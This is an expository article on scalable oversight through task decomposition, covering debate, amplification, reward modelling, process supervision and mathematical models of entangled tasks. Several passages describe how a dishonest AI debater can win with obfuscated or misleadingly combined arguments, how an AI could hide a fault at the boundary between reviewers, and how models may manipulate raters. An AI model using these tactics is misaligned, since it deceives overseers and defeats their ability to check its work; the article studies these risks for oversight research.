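# When linked knowledge limits splitting tasks for human oversight of AI

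## How oversight by splitting a task works and what it assumes

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably judge unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the oversight of systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Several of the field's best-known methods use decomposition, in which someone divides a task or claim into parts, often repeatedly to form a tree, and people judge the smallest parts instead of the whole. A group of ordinary reviewers might then supervise work that none of them understands, provided each part can be judged with little knowledge of the others. If the parts depend on one another, reviewers can approve every part even when the whole is wrong.

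### Why people cannot simply grade the output

When a task has no automatic score, developers commonly have people grade a model's output and train the model towards what the graders prefer. This requires graders to tell good output from bad, and sometimes they can't, even on fairly ordinary work. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) gives the example of an AI mediator that condenses the opinions of 1,000 people into one statement. Checking whether the model made up some of those opinions would take a great deal of reading. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists harder cases, including machine code and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come late.

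Waiting for results mostly doesn't solve the problem. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) point out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that one could judge an economic policy by several years of growth, but a model would learn very slowly from such feedback. Developers then use a quicker substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a model that optimises it hard enough may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Training on direct human approval has a related weakness. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that it concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

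Splitting a task is meant to bring graders back to questions they can answer. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the non-profit research organisation Ought, calls this supervising the process instead of the outcome. It compares this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers trusted because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, though they had never watched an earlier copy succeed.

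### Four schemes

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by delegating subquestions to AI assistants, and a model is then trained on the result. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the current model X. H reads a question and picks a helpful subquestion, which a copy of X answers. After a fixed number of these exchanges, H answers the original question, and X is trained to produce that answer without the intermediate steps. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone and X learns only what H could have answered without help. Once X has learned that much, H can use its help to answer slightly harder questions, X is trained on those answers, and the process repeats.

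The person splits the task, reviews the subanswers and combines them into an answer to the whole. (In practice, a second model soon imitates the person to save labour.) For a choice between two designs for a city's public transport, H might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and each of these questions breaks down further. Combining the answers takes value judgements, such as which risks a city should accept, and X is meant to learn these in the process. The split only has to let the team of copies do somewhat better than a single copy, since later rounds build on the gain. Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five algorithmic puzzles that can be split exactly. For example, applying a permutation 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times more. A hand-written program stood in for H, and they say the experiments give no evidence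 on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

Recursive reward modelling splits up the evaluation of an agent's work. A reward model learns from a user's feedback how to score an agent's behaviour. Leike and colleagues propose training a first agent on tasks simple enough for the user to score unaided, then using it to help the user score a second, more capable agent, and repeating this with further agents. If the agent in training writes fantasy novels, assistants can summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop, so the user need not read every book in full. The user decides which aspects to delegate and combines the reports into one score. Leike and colleagues warn that the list of aspects "needs to be exhaustive", because an agent may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They suggest having one agent propose the list and another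 look for gaps. They leave open whether mistakes by earlier agents grow with each step.

Debate leaves the splitting to the AI systems. Two of them argue until the dispute narrows to a single point, which a human judges. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduces the scheme with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point still in dispute, and no one works through the rest of the tree of possible arguments. The judge infers that the rest would have led to the same result, because each debater had every reason to attack the other's weakest point. A mathematical example shows more clearly how the parts recombine. Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous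 number, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. The two halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one of the halves is false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The last scheme is process supervision, in which people grade each step of a piece of reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared it with grading only the final result, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on harder problems with models built on GPT-4. Here the model does the splitting, by writing one step per line. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, about 800,000 of them across 75,000 solutions, and stopped at the first mistake. A reward model learned to predict the marks. Its score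 for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, which Lightman and colleagues compute as a product:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with twenty steps scored at 0.98 each gets a score of about 0.67. When this reward model picked the best of many attempts at each problem, its choices were correct for 78% of a set of competition problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers. However, the graders could see the problem and the earlier steps, which gave them much more information than a reviewer who saw one step by itself would have.

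These methods are not yet in routine use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-level supervision for agents in real use, because the evidence for debate is mostly theoretical and the evidence for step-level supervision comes mainly from mathematics and code.

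### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought named the conjecture behind these schemes "factored cognition". *Factored Cognition* examines whether people can solve difficult problems by combining "small and mostly context-free contributions" from agents who do not know the big picture. In its thought experiment, you have fifteen minutes at a computer to answer a question and can delegate to 100 very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can delegate to 100 copies of its own, so the third level has a million copies. The hypothesis is that a large enough tree of this kind could answer questions far beyond what one person could answer in one sitting.

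In a 2018 talk, Ought described how to set this up with real people. Each participant gets a workspace with one question in it, and can write notes, reply, or pose subquestions, which go to other participants. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. For anything too large to send, such as a book, the recipient gets a pointer they can open piece by piece. Participants have only a short time, which keeps anyone from building up an understanding of the problem that never appears in writing. A subtask therefore has to be solvable by someone who knows nothing of the wider task except what the question contains. A part's interface is everything that the person working on it is told about the other parts. The hypothesis is that difficult problems break down into parts with small interfaces.

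A tree of tiny steps can run any algorithm, so Ought reasons that if factored cognition fails on a problem, it fails because people working in short separate stints cannot come up with the right program. One case in the talk that looks especially hard is a problem posed halfway through a mathematics textbook. By that point, a reader has solved dozens of easier problems, learned concepts and developed a feel for what works. Someone with fifteen minutes has none of that background, and it is not obvious what to write in the question to supply it. Ought later tested factored cognition by having people judge arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

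### Two assumptions

All four schemes assume that local checks are reliable and that recombination preserves correctness. In a local check, a reviewer judges one part without seeing the rest of the task, and the check is reliable if the parts the reviewer approves are sound. Recombination preserves correctness if sound parts make a sound whole. A task is separable if both assumptions hold while the interfaces stay small.

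The first assumption is a matter of degree. If a task has 100 parts and each check is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%. More reviewers and better instructions can raise that chance. But where the second assumption is false, checking the parts more carefully doesn't help, because even reviewers who judged every part correctly would approve a bad whole.

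Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, find both assumptions in the existing protocols and doubt both for one important job: deciding from a body of research whether a new AI model is safe. Some of the subtasks would still be hard calls, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. They think splitting remains useful as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole. Recombination worries them more. Debate treats a claim as the end of a deductive argument, in which true premises and valid steps guarantee the conclusion, while a safety assessment has to weigh uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason. Irving and colleagues had seen part of this in 2018. Zooming in on one line of evidence works perfectly, they wrote, when the lines combine by something as simple as addition, and may not work in general. (Debate has a further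 difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument is wrong somewhere and no debater can say where.)

### Four forms of entanglement

Entanglement is the failure of separability, and it takes at least four forms. One example can show them all. Suppose an AI system writes a plan for a factory that makes lithium-ion batteries. The plan is too long and varied for one person to judge, so the owners send the part on materials to a chemist, the part on air handling to a ventilation engineer and the part on shifts to a staffing manager. All three reviewers are competent and careful, and they approve their parts.

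The right choice in one part of a task can depend on what was chosen in another. For example, workers have to fill battery cells in very dry air, but their breath and sweat are a major source of moisture. An engineer approves dryers sized for eight people, while a manager approves a handover at which two shifts of eight share the room for half an hour. The dryers are then too small for the sixteen people in the room. Either staggering the shifts or installing bigger dryers would solve the problem.

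Splitting a task can leave a reviewer with **missing context** when a part cannot be judged without knowledge that its interface leaves out. For example, a common solvent for coating electrodes can harm an unborn child, so the chemist approves it on the usual condition that pregnant workers stay off the coating line. The manager's sheet says only that each shift needs two trained operators, so the manager approves a rota with no reserve to replace an operator who becomes pregnant. Including the chemist's condition on the sheet would have prevented this, but whoever drew up the sheet would have had to know that it mattered. No such line can be written in advance for the dryers and the handover, because the right number depends on a decision that someone else has yet to make.

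A **flaw of the whole** lies in no single part and appears only when the parts are taken together. The chemist approves a sensor that needs two minutes to confirm a vapour leak. The manager approves a duty post two minutes' walk from the switch for the emergency fans. The engineer approves fans that reach full speed in two minutes. Each delay is normal in its own trade, but together they take six minutes, and the vapour becomes explosive after five. Shortening any one of them would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to blame one reviewer. The line between this and interacting choices is not sharp, but in a flaw of the whole, the thing to check is a total that no reviewer had.

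Irving and colleagues describe the same problem in debates about processes that involve chance. A dishonest debater presenting a simulation can choose the random events so that each step is plausible but the end result is extremely improbable. One coin landing heads is unremarkable, but the chance of fifty in a row is about one in 10¹⁵. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) measured some of what checking parts misses by comparing AI judges that graded research agents piece by piece with judges that graded the whole response. Piecewise judging was better at finding omitted evidence and stalled steps, while judging the whole was better at noticing that the work had drifted off topic or that the agent's reflection was shallow. Judges of the whole response tended to miss local faults in the longer text, so judging the whole does not replace checking the parts.

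**Shared error** occurs when parts that look independent rest on the same assumption or bias and fail together. The plan gives the factory's output as 10,000 cells a day, which the AI system took from a pilot line, but the full line will make 40,000. The chemist checks the solvent stocks against the wrong figure, the engineer the airflow and the manager the headcount. The planned amounts are consistent with each other, but all are too small. Worse, the agreement looks like confirmation. If each reviewer would miss a fatal fault one time in ten, and their misses were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. But if the same wrong figure makes all three miss it, the chance stays at one in ten.

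Bowkis and colleagues give a research example in which ten papers each present evidence that a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim), but all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave. Such links can be hard to find even when someone looks for them, because papers can be dependent as a group even if every pair is independent. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and sets a third to heads when they match and tails when they don't, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

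### Between fields and between steps

The factory's troubles arise between fields of knowledge, whereas the parts in process supervision are steps within one field. A mathematician who doubts step twelve can go back and read the first eleven, but the chemist who doubts the fans may not be able to judge the engineer's pages even after reading them.

Much of the evidence on splitting tasks concerns splitting them into steps. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether process supervision carries over from mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, to medicine, law or biology. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* cautions that grading the steps and grading the result probably agree more closely in mathematics than elsewhere. But other fields may not always be harder to split than mathematics. Engineers and chemists have had a long time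 to develop data sheets and building codes for each other's use, while the steps of a new proof have no equivalent.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder, until no single expert can answer a question that crosses fields. A specialist may still be able to say that the answer in their own field is wrong. The paper proposes sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist and using these rejections to estimate how well a model performs and to train it. This method suits questions with a fixed list of answers. The factory plan has no such list, and a specialist looking only at their own field could not see most of its faults.

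### Splitting to solve and splitting to check

Amplification is a way of dividing a task in order to do it, while debate, process supervision and recursive reward modelling are mainly ways of dividing finished work in order to judge it.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes how the first kind goes wrong when an AI agent reviews a company's software subscriptions. The agent converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes the contracts easy to compare but hides that one annual contract renews next week. The agent notes that automated accounts produce most of the activity but then passes on only the human logins, so a heavily used tool looks unused. It also cancels a cheap tool and breaks another that depended on it. These errors involve the same forms of entanglement, here among the pieces of a single agent's work.

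Work that is hard to solve in pieces may still be easy to check in pieces. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding one can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick and easy to divide, since one person can check that each link exists and another that each point occurs once. Christiano and colleagues concede that dividing an interesting problem and solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than considering it whole, and they regard it as a strength of amplification that the trained model is free to consider the whole problem. Evidence that people solve problems badly in isolated pieces would therefore not by itself show that they would check solutions badly in pieces.

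*FormalJudge* (2026) splits checking about as finely as possible. Language models answer single yes-or-no questions about what an agent did, each needing only a small part of the record, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, combines the answers by strict logic. This step makes no logical mistakes, but it covers only the requirements that someone turned into questions, so the method still depends on a form of the exhaustive list that Leike and colleagues require. In the factory, a question about the total delay after a leak would have caught the problem with the fans, but the owners had divided the review by profession, and no profession's list included that question.

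## Mathematical models of problems that split cleanly and problems that do not

Whether a task splits cleanly depends on how its parts affect one another. Economists, biologists and mathematicians have studied this with models in which every link between parts is a known number. Everyone in these models judges their own part correctly, so a bad overall result must come from how the task was divided.

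### Strong links and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) described the favourable case, a "nearly decomposable" system, whose parts fall into groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A version with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each is small enough to write out. Each number is the rate at which one cubicle warms another, in degrees per hour for every degree of difference between them.

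| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.4 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0 | – | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.4 | – |

The large numbers form two blocks along the diagonal, and the rest are close to zero. Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 16 and 10. After five hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.4 degrees and both in room B are at about 13.6. The two rooms take about 200 hours to come within a quarter of a degree of each other, near 19 degrees.

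Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, proved the general result. As the links between groups shrink towards zero, one can describe the system as a set of independent groups plus a summary system with one variable per group. Each group behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in aggregate in the long run. The interface between two rooms is then about as small as it can get, because someone forecasting room A for next month needs only one number about room B, its average temperature, and can ignore the cubicles.

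They do need that number, though. Someone who ignored room B would predict that room A stays at 25 degrees forever, which is wrong by only 0.6 degrees after five hours but by 6 degrees in the end. Weak links take a long time to matter, but they determine where the whole system settles. The approximation also requires the two time scales to be far apart. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes* reports that it is quite robust when they are, and suggests that it fails for systems that are not really nearly decomposable.

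Simon conceded that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, but he thought nature was full of them, and he explained why with a story about two watchmakers. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and each time they add a part there is a 1% chance that a phone call interrupts them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins the units in tens, so he loses only a little work each time. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that grow in stages should therefore tend to consist of stable and fairly independent parts.

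Simon also raised a less comfortable possibility, which is that the world may look this way because people fail to notice or understand whatever isn't built like this. His watchmaker argument may not carry over to a plan that an AI system writes in one go, since such a plan never had to survive in unfinished form. (It might still inherit the divisions of the human work the system learned from.)

### Dead ends

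The building example involves no choices. When people do make choices, even a design with only two parts can get stuck at a point where changing either part alone doesn't improve it. Suppose two specialists each pick option A or option B for their own part. The table gives the value of the finished design for each combination of choices.

| | Second specialist picks A | Second specialist picks B |
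|---|---|---|
| First specialist picks A | 6 | 4 |
| First specialist picks B | 3 | 10 |

The current design is (A, A), worth 6. If only the first specialist switches to B, the value falls to 3, and if only the second switches, it falls to 4. Each specialist therefore correctly reports that changing their own part alone would not help. But the best design is (B, B), worth 10. To find it, someone has to consider changing both parts at once.

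The four scores average 5.75. The first specialist's choice moves the score up or down by 0.75, the second's by 1.25, and whether the two choices match moves it by 2.25. The trap arises because matching matters more than either choice does by itself, so neither specialist can gain by moving first.

The NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced with a colleague in 1987, extends this to larger problems. A system has N parts, each with two possible states. Each part adds an amount to the system's value that depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. For each part, the modeller draws one amount at random for every combination of these K+1 states. Buzas and Dinitz (2021) proved in *An analysis of NK landscapes* that the value of any such system can be written as a sum of effects of single parts and effects of combinations, the same form used above for the two specialists.

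With K=0, the parts do not interact, so improving each part separately produces the best whole. Simon's example of a faulty safe shows how much easier this makes a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500 attempts.

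At the other extreme, K=N−1, every part depends on all the others. Changing one part redraws every contribution, so the value of a combination reveals nothing about the values of its neighbours, the N combinations that differ from it in a single part. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, give the short argument for how many dead ends there are, meaning combinations that no single change improves. A combination is a dead end if it beats all N of its neighbours, and the chance of being the best of N+1 random values is 1/(N+1). There are 2ᴺ combinations, so

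expected number of dead ends = 2ᴺ / (N + 1)

For N=10, about 93 of the 1,024 combinations are dead ends, and for N=20, about 50,000 are. Only one of these dead ends is the best combination overall, which counts as a dead end because no change can improve it.

Even a few links between parts can produce many dead ends. Durrett and Limic studied parts arranged in a ring, where each part depends on the K parts that follow it. Their bounds for K=1 imply that each part added to a long ring multiplies the expected number of dead ends by between 1.14 and 1.21. When they simulated rings of 96 parts, the number of dead ends ranged from 128 to about 32 million.

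Durrett and Limic also found that occasionally a part in such a ring has one setting that is best whatever its neighbours' settings are. They call this a cut point. Because each part is linked only to the next one in the ring, the stretches between cut points can be solved separately. Cut points also keep dead ends from being far from the best solution. In one simulated ring of 256 parts, a typical dead end differed from the best combination in only 40 to 75 parts, whereas two random combinations would differ in about 128.

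### Organisations that divide the work wrongly

*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) combined Simon's blocks with Kauffman's random contributions to study what happens when an organisation divides its decisions among teams in the wrong way. Its simulated firm makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, which form five groups of six, with many links inside each group and a few between groups. The managers do not know this structure and may set up anywhere from one to 30 teams. In each period, every team considers reversing one of its decisions and does so if that would improve the performance of its own part. Performance runs from 0 to 1, and random decisions score about 0.5 on average.

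Firms with the correct five teams reached an average performance of 0.680 after 100 periods. A single team in charge of everything reached 0.663 in that time and 0.685 by period 1,000. It was slower partly because it could try only one change per period. With 30 teams of one decision each, performance hardly improved after the tenth period and cycled between 0.565 and 0.575. Each team kept improving its own decision in ways that made another team's worse, and that team then changed its decision too. Firms with three or six teams did about as well as firms with five, so small mistakes in the division did little harm, but firms with ten teams did measurably worse.

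Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that people who do not know a problem's true structure should err towards dividing it into parts that are too large. The exception they found was firms that only copy whole parts from one another and never adjust anything themselves, which did better to err towards parts that are too small. They had trouble thinking of real cases of this.

In a second model, the teams have better information. *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving* (Marengo and Dosi, 2005) simulates a version in which a team keeps a change only if the whole performs at least as well as before. The teams can never spoil each other's work, but they can get stuck. On a problem with 12 choices that no division handles perfectly, separate teams for each choice improved much faster over the first 180 rounds than one team in charge of all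 12, but then stopped improving for good. The single team was slow but reached the best solution after more than 3,000 rounds.

Giving each team more information therefore replaces one failure with another. Teams that see only their own results can keep cycling through the same designs without settling. If they see the overall result, they stop at the first design that none of them can improve alone, as the two specialists did. Sometimes teams can get stuck this way however the problem is divided. Marengo and Dosi prove this with a case in which the second-best solution differs from the best in every choice, so anyone starting from it has to change everything at once to reach the best. The table for the two specialists is the smallest example.

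A short trial can favour the wrong way of dividing work. In Marengo and Dosi's simulations, a trial that ended after 180 rounds would have favoured the finest division. They expect competition between firms to have the same effect, because firms that divide their work too finely get ahead early and may drive out slower firms that would have done better in the end.

But a reviewer rarely needs the best possible plan. If 6 is good enough, the two specialists did nothing wrong by approving (A, A). Marengo and Dosi also tested this on 100 random problems of 12 choices, none of which could be divided without the risk of missing the best solution. When they accepted any of several top solutions, smaller teams were enough, and reducing the largest team's size by one halved the expected search time. How finely one can divide a task therefore depends partly on how much solution quality one is willing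 to give up.

### Checking a finished answer in pieces

These simulations are about finding a solution, and checking one can be far easier to divide. Someone filling in a Sudoku has to keep most of the grid in mind, because a digit in one corner can rule out another at the far side. In a finished grid, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9 once. Twenty-seven people could check one of these each, seeing only nine of the 81 cells, though someone would also have to compare the grid with the printed clues. Similarly, a logic formula may consist of thousands of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", all of which must hold. Finding values that satisfy every condition can be extremely hard, but a reviewer can check whether proposed values satisfy any one of these conditions by looking at three values.

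Cook (1971), in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, proved that any yes-or-no problem can be translated into a question about a logic formula if a computer can quickly verify a proposed solution. Leonid Levin found the result independently, and it is now called the Cook–Levin theorem.

The standard proof writes a computation out as a table. Each row records the machine's whole memory at one moment, and the row below records it one step later. The proof uses a simple machine that works on one spot in memory at a time, so each cell's contents depend only on the three nearest cells in the row above. A reviewer can therefore check the table through a window two rows high and three cells wide. If the top row holds the right input and every window is consistent with the machine's rules, the bottom row holds the right output. Neighbouring windows overlap, and a reviewer needs to know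 only the shared cells of another reviewer's part.

This means people can check any computation in tiny pieces, however entangled the problem, provided someone writes down every step. The number of pieces is a serious obstacle. A computation of 1,000 steps may need around a million windows, and reviewers cannot safely skip any, because one wrong cell can change the final answer. (Much of the theory of debate concerns how far a conclusion depends on each of its subclaims.) Checking the windows also confirms only that the machine followed its program. If the program was wrong for the problem, or started from a wrong figure such as the battery factory's 10,000 cells a day, every window would still pass.

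### When no part carries any information

Sometimes a reviewer who sees one part of a plan learns nothing about whether the whole plan is safe. Suppose two trains are due to pass each other on a double-track line, and a controller assigns each one to the north or the south track. The plan is safe only if the trains are on different tracks. One reviewer sees only the first train's assignment, and another sees only the second's. If each train was equally likely to be assigned to either track, independently of the other, neither reviewer learns anything about whether the trains will collide.

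Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Each setting alone carries 0 bits about safety, while the two together carry 1 bit, which is all there is to know. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) calls this the canonical example of information that only the whole provides. A reviewer with one setting can say nothing useful about safety, whereas each of the two specialists could at least say truthfully what a change of their own would do.

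The same can happen with more parts. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) works through an example with three inputs that provide the information only when all three are combined. If a machine with 100 switches is safe only when an odd number of them are on, a reviewer who has seen 99 of the switches still knows nothing about whether the machine is safe.

Yet checking whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even is easy to divide. Each reviewer looks at one switch, hears from the previous reviewer whether the count so far is odd or even, and passes on the updated answer, which is a single bit. So a part that carries no information by itself can still be checked separately, as long as somebody has set up the right running tally.

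Another remedy is to limit the choices beforehand. If eastbound trains always take the south track and westbound trains the north, each reviewer can check one train against the rule without knowing about the other. The railway gives up the opposite arrangement, which would be equally safe. Building codes seem to work partly like this. The computer scientist David Parnas's advice on dividing software also involves deciding in advance what each part may depend on in the others.

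### Links that nobody has listed

Both remedies require someone to know that the two settings affect each other. The links are given in these models, but people rarely have a full list of them in real tasks. This is the models' most important omission. A design with only 30 settings has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three that might interact. Even complete data may not make the links obvious. In one example from *Multivariate information measures*, two inputs jointly determine the outcome and a third is irrelevant. Two of the four measures of joint information compared in the paper showed no joint effect, because they detect only interactions among all three inputs.

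Calculating a good division does not look promising either. Marengo and Dosi argue that finding the best division of a problem is harder than solving the problem. Their own procedure starts from a ranking of every possible solution, so anyone able to use it would already know the answer. When they applied it to random NK problems with 12 parts, they usually found no perfect division, or only one in which a single team handled nearly everything, even when K was very small. They also point out that people can sometimes remove a link by describing the problem differently. The train controller could record which track the first train takes and whether the second train takes the other track, and safety would then depend only on the second entry. But the controller has to understand the danger already to think of this.

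Ethiraj and Levinthal describe the choice of parts as a guess and illustrate it with an account of Intel's Itanium chip. As many as 500 people worked on it, in separate groups that did not know exactly how their pieces would fit together. When a manager first assembled the pieces in 1996, the chip as a whole was too large to manufacture economically. Later, engineers sped up slow signals in one part and upset the timing in others, so a single change could affect the work of several hundred people. The original plan had not allowed for these interactions.

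Intel's engineers could talk to each other and redraw the plan, which the simulated teams cannot do. The models may therefore exaggerate the damage that a bad division does among people who work together. They fit more closely where a reviewer sees one part and a fixed interface, as in the oversight schemes, or where AI agents pass each other short summaries that leave things out. But the models understate the risk of deliberate faults, because their links are random and nobody in them wants a bad design to pass. An AI system that wanted one to pass could place the fault exactly at the boundary between two reviewers' parts.

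## What the theory of debate proves about which arguments can be checked in parts

The theory of debate treats a debate as a game with fixed rules in which one player may be trying to get a false claim accepted. The central question is which arguments let an honest player beat any dishonest one. Work since 2018 has narrowed the answer to one property of an argument, the number of its subclaims that would have to be false for the conclusion to be false.

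### The formal model

The papers on debate share a basic model, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents most clearly. The model starts with a claim x that is either true or false. A debater splits x into q subclaims and says whether each is true. A recombination rule, which everyone accepts before the debate, then computes the answer to x from the answers to the subclaims. The rule might be that x is true if all the subclaims are, or if most of them are. Each subclaim is split in the same way, through d levels, until the questions at the bottom are simple enough for a person to answer. A full tree has qᵈ bottom questions.

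The model treats the person as an oracle, a term from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. An oracle is a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step. Its answer depends only on the text of the question, not on earlier questions or the rest of the plan.

The oracle expresses the separability assumption mathematically. Local checks are reliable because the oracle's answers are correct by definition. Sound parts make a sound whole because the recombination rule must give the right answer for x whenever the answers to the subclaims are right. The interfaces stay small because each question has a limited length. In the battery factory, the ventilation engineer could have answered "Are these dryers large enough for sixteen people?" correctly without seeing the rest of the plan, but someone first had to put the number sixteen into the question.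 The model assumes that a debater can do this.

The theorems assume that human knowledge is separable, so they cannot show that it is. One of their main lessons is that separability isn't enough for debate to work.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

For their 2018 result, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary fast algorithm H, which reads a finished debate about a question q and names the winner. A judge working alone can settle only the questions it can solve quickly. If an AI system proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, such as a Sudoku. Letting a second system reply extends the range further, and so does each extra round. Alice can win if there is an opening statement x₁ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a good next statement, and so on to the end:

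∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Irving and colleagues proved that debates of this kind can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. They include counting primes by repeated halving and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Halving also works for simulations that involve no chance. In each round, Bob says which half of the remaining steps contains an error. After about thirty rounds, a dispute over a billion steps is narrowed to a single step, which the judge checks.

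The judge may not even need to understand the terms in an argument to check it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that "the free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has no idea what a functor is can still see that Alice is wrong. In theory, the judge of a hundred-statement debate only needs to be able to follow any three consecutive statements. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and they say that whether people can judge such steps without missing a hidden flaw is an open empirical question.

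A more serious weakness of the theorem is that Bob must know which half contains the error. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows, but a real AI system in his place often would not.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but could not work out the answer themselves.

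Dishonest debaters had several tactics that better rules could block. One was to make claims that were each true but misleading together, so that no single claim contained the flaw. To counter this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer was better given the claims. The honest debater could then challenge how the claims were combined instead of having to pick one of them to dispute.

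They found no remedy for what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often split a false claim so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the original claim is true, and about 50% likely to be true if the original claim is false. The debater then argues for the subclaim and argues that it implies the original claim, and can extend each of these arguments in the same way. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the original claim easily.

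Formal logic gives an exact version. Let F be a false claim and A an unrelated statement that nobody can settle. The dishonest debater asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. So exactly one of the two assertions is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. A slightly more elaborate version of this trick splits both assertions again and still leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false.

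Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors that is very hard to compute.

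The judge can't safely reject every long argument in which nobody can vouch for every step, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest opponent can say that a correct proof surely contains a mistake somewhere, though no one can say where. Checking a random step rarely tells the two kinds of argument apart, because every step of the honest one is correct and so is almost every step of the dishonest one. One of the honest physics arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to decide a single step properly.

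The evidence from these debates is a set of worked examples, with no count of how often the tactic succeeded. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example itself would cause trouble, because the honest debater could probably persuade a judge that the proof of the quick test is much easier to check than the search for factors. They also found the tactic's value less clear in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has simpler ways to confuse people. Still, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

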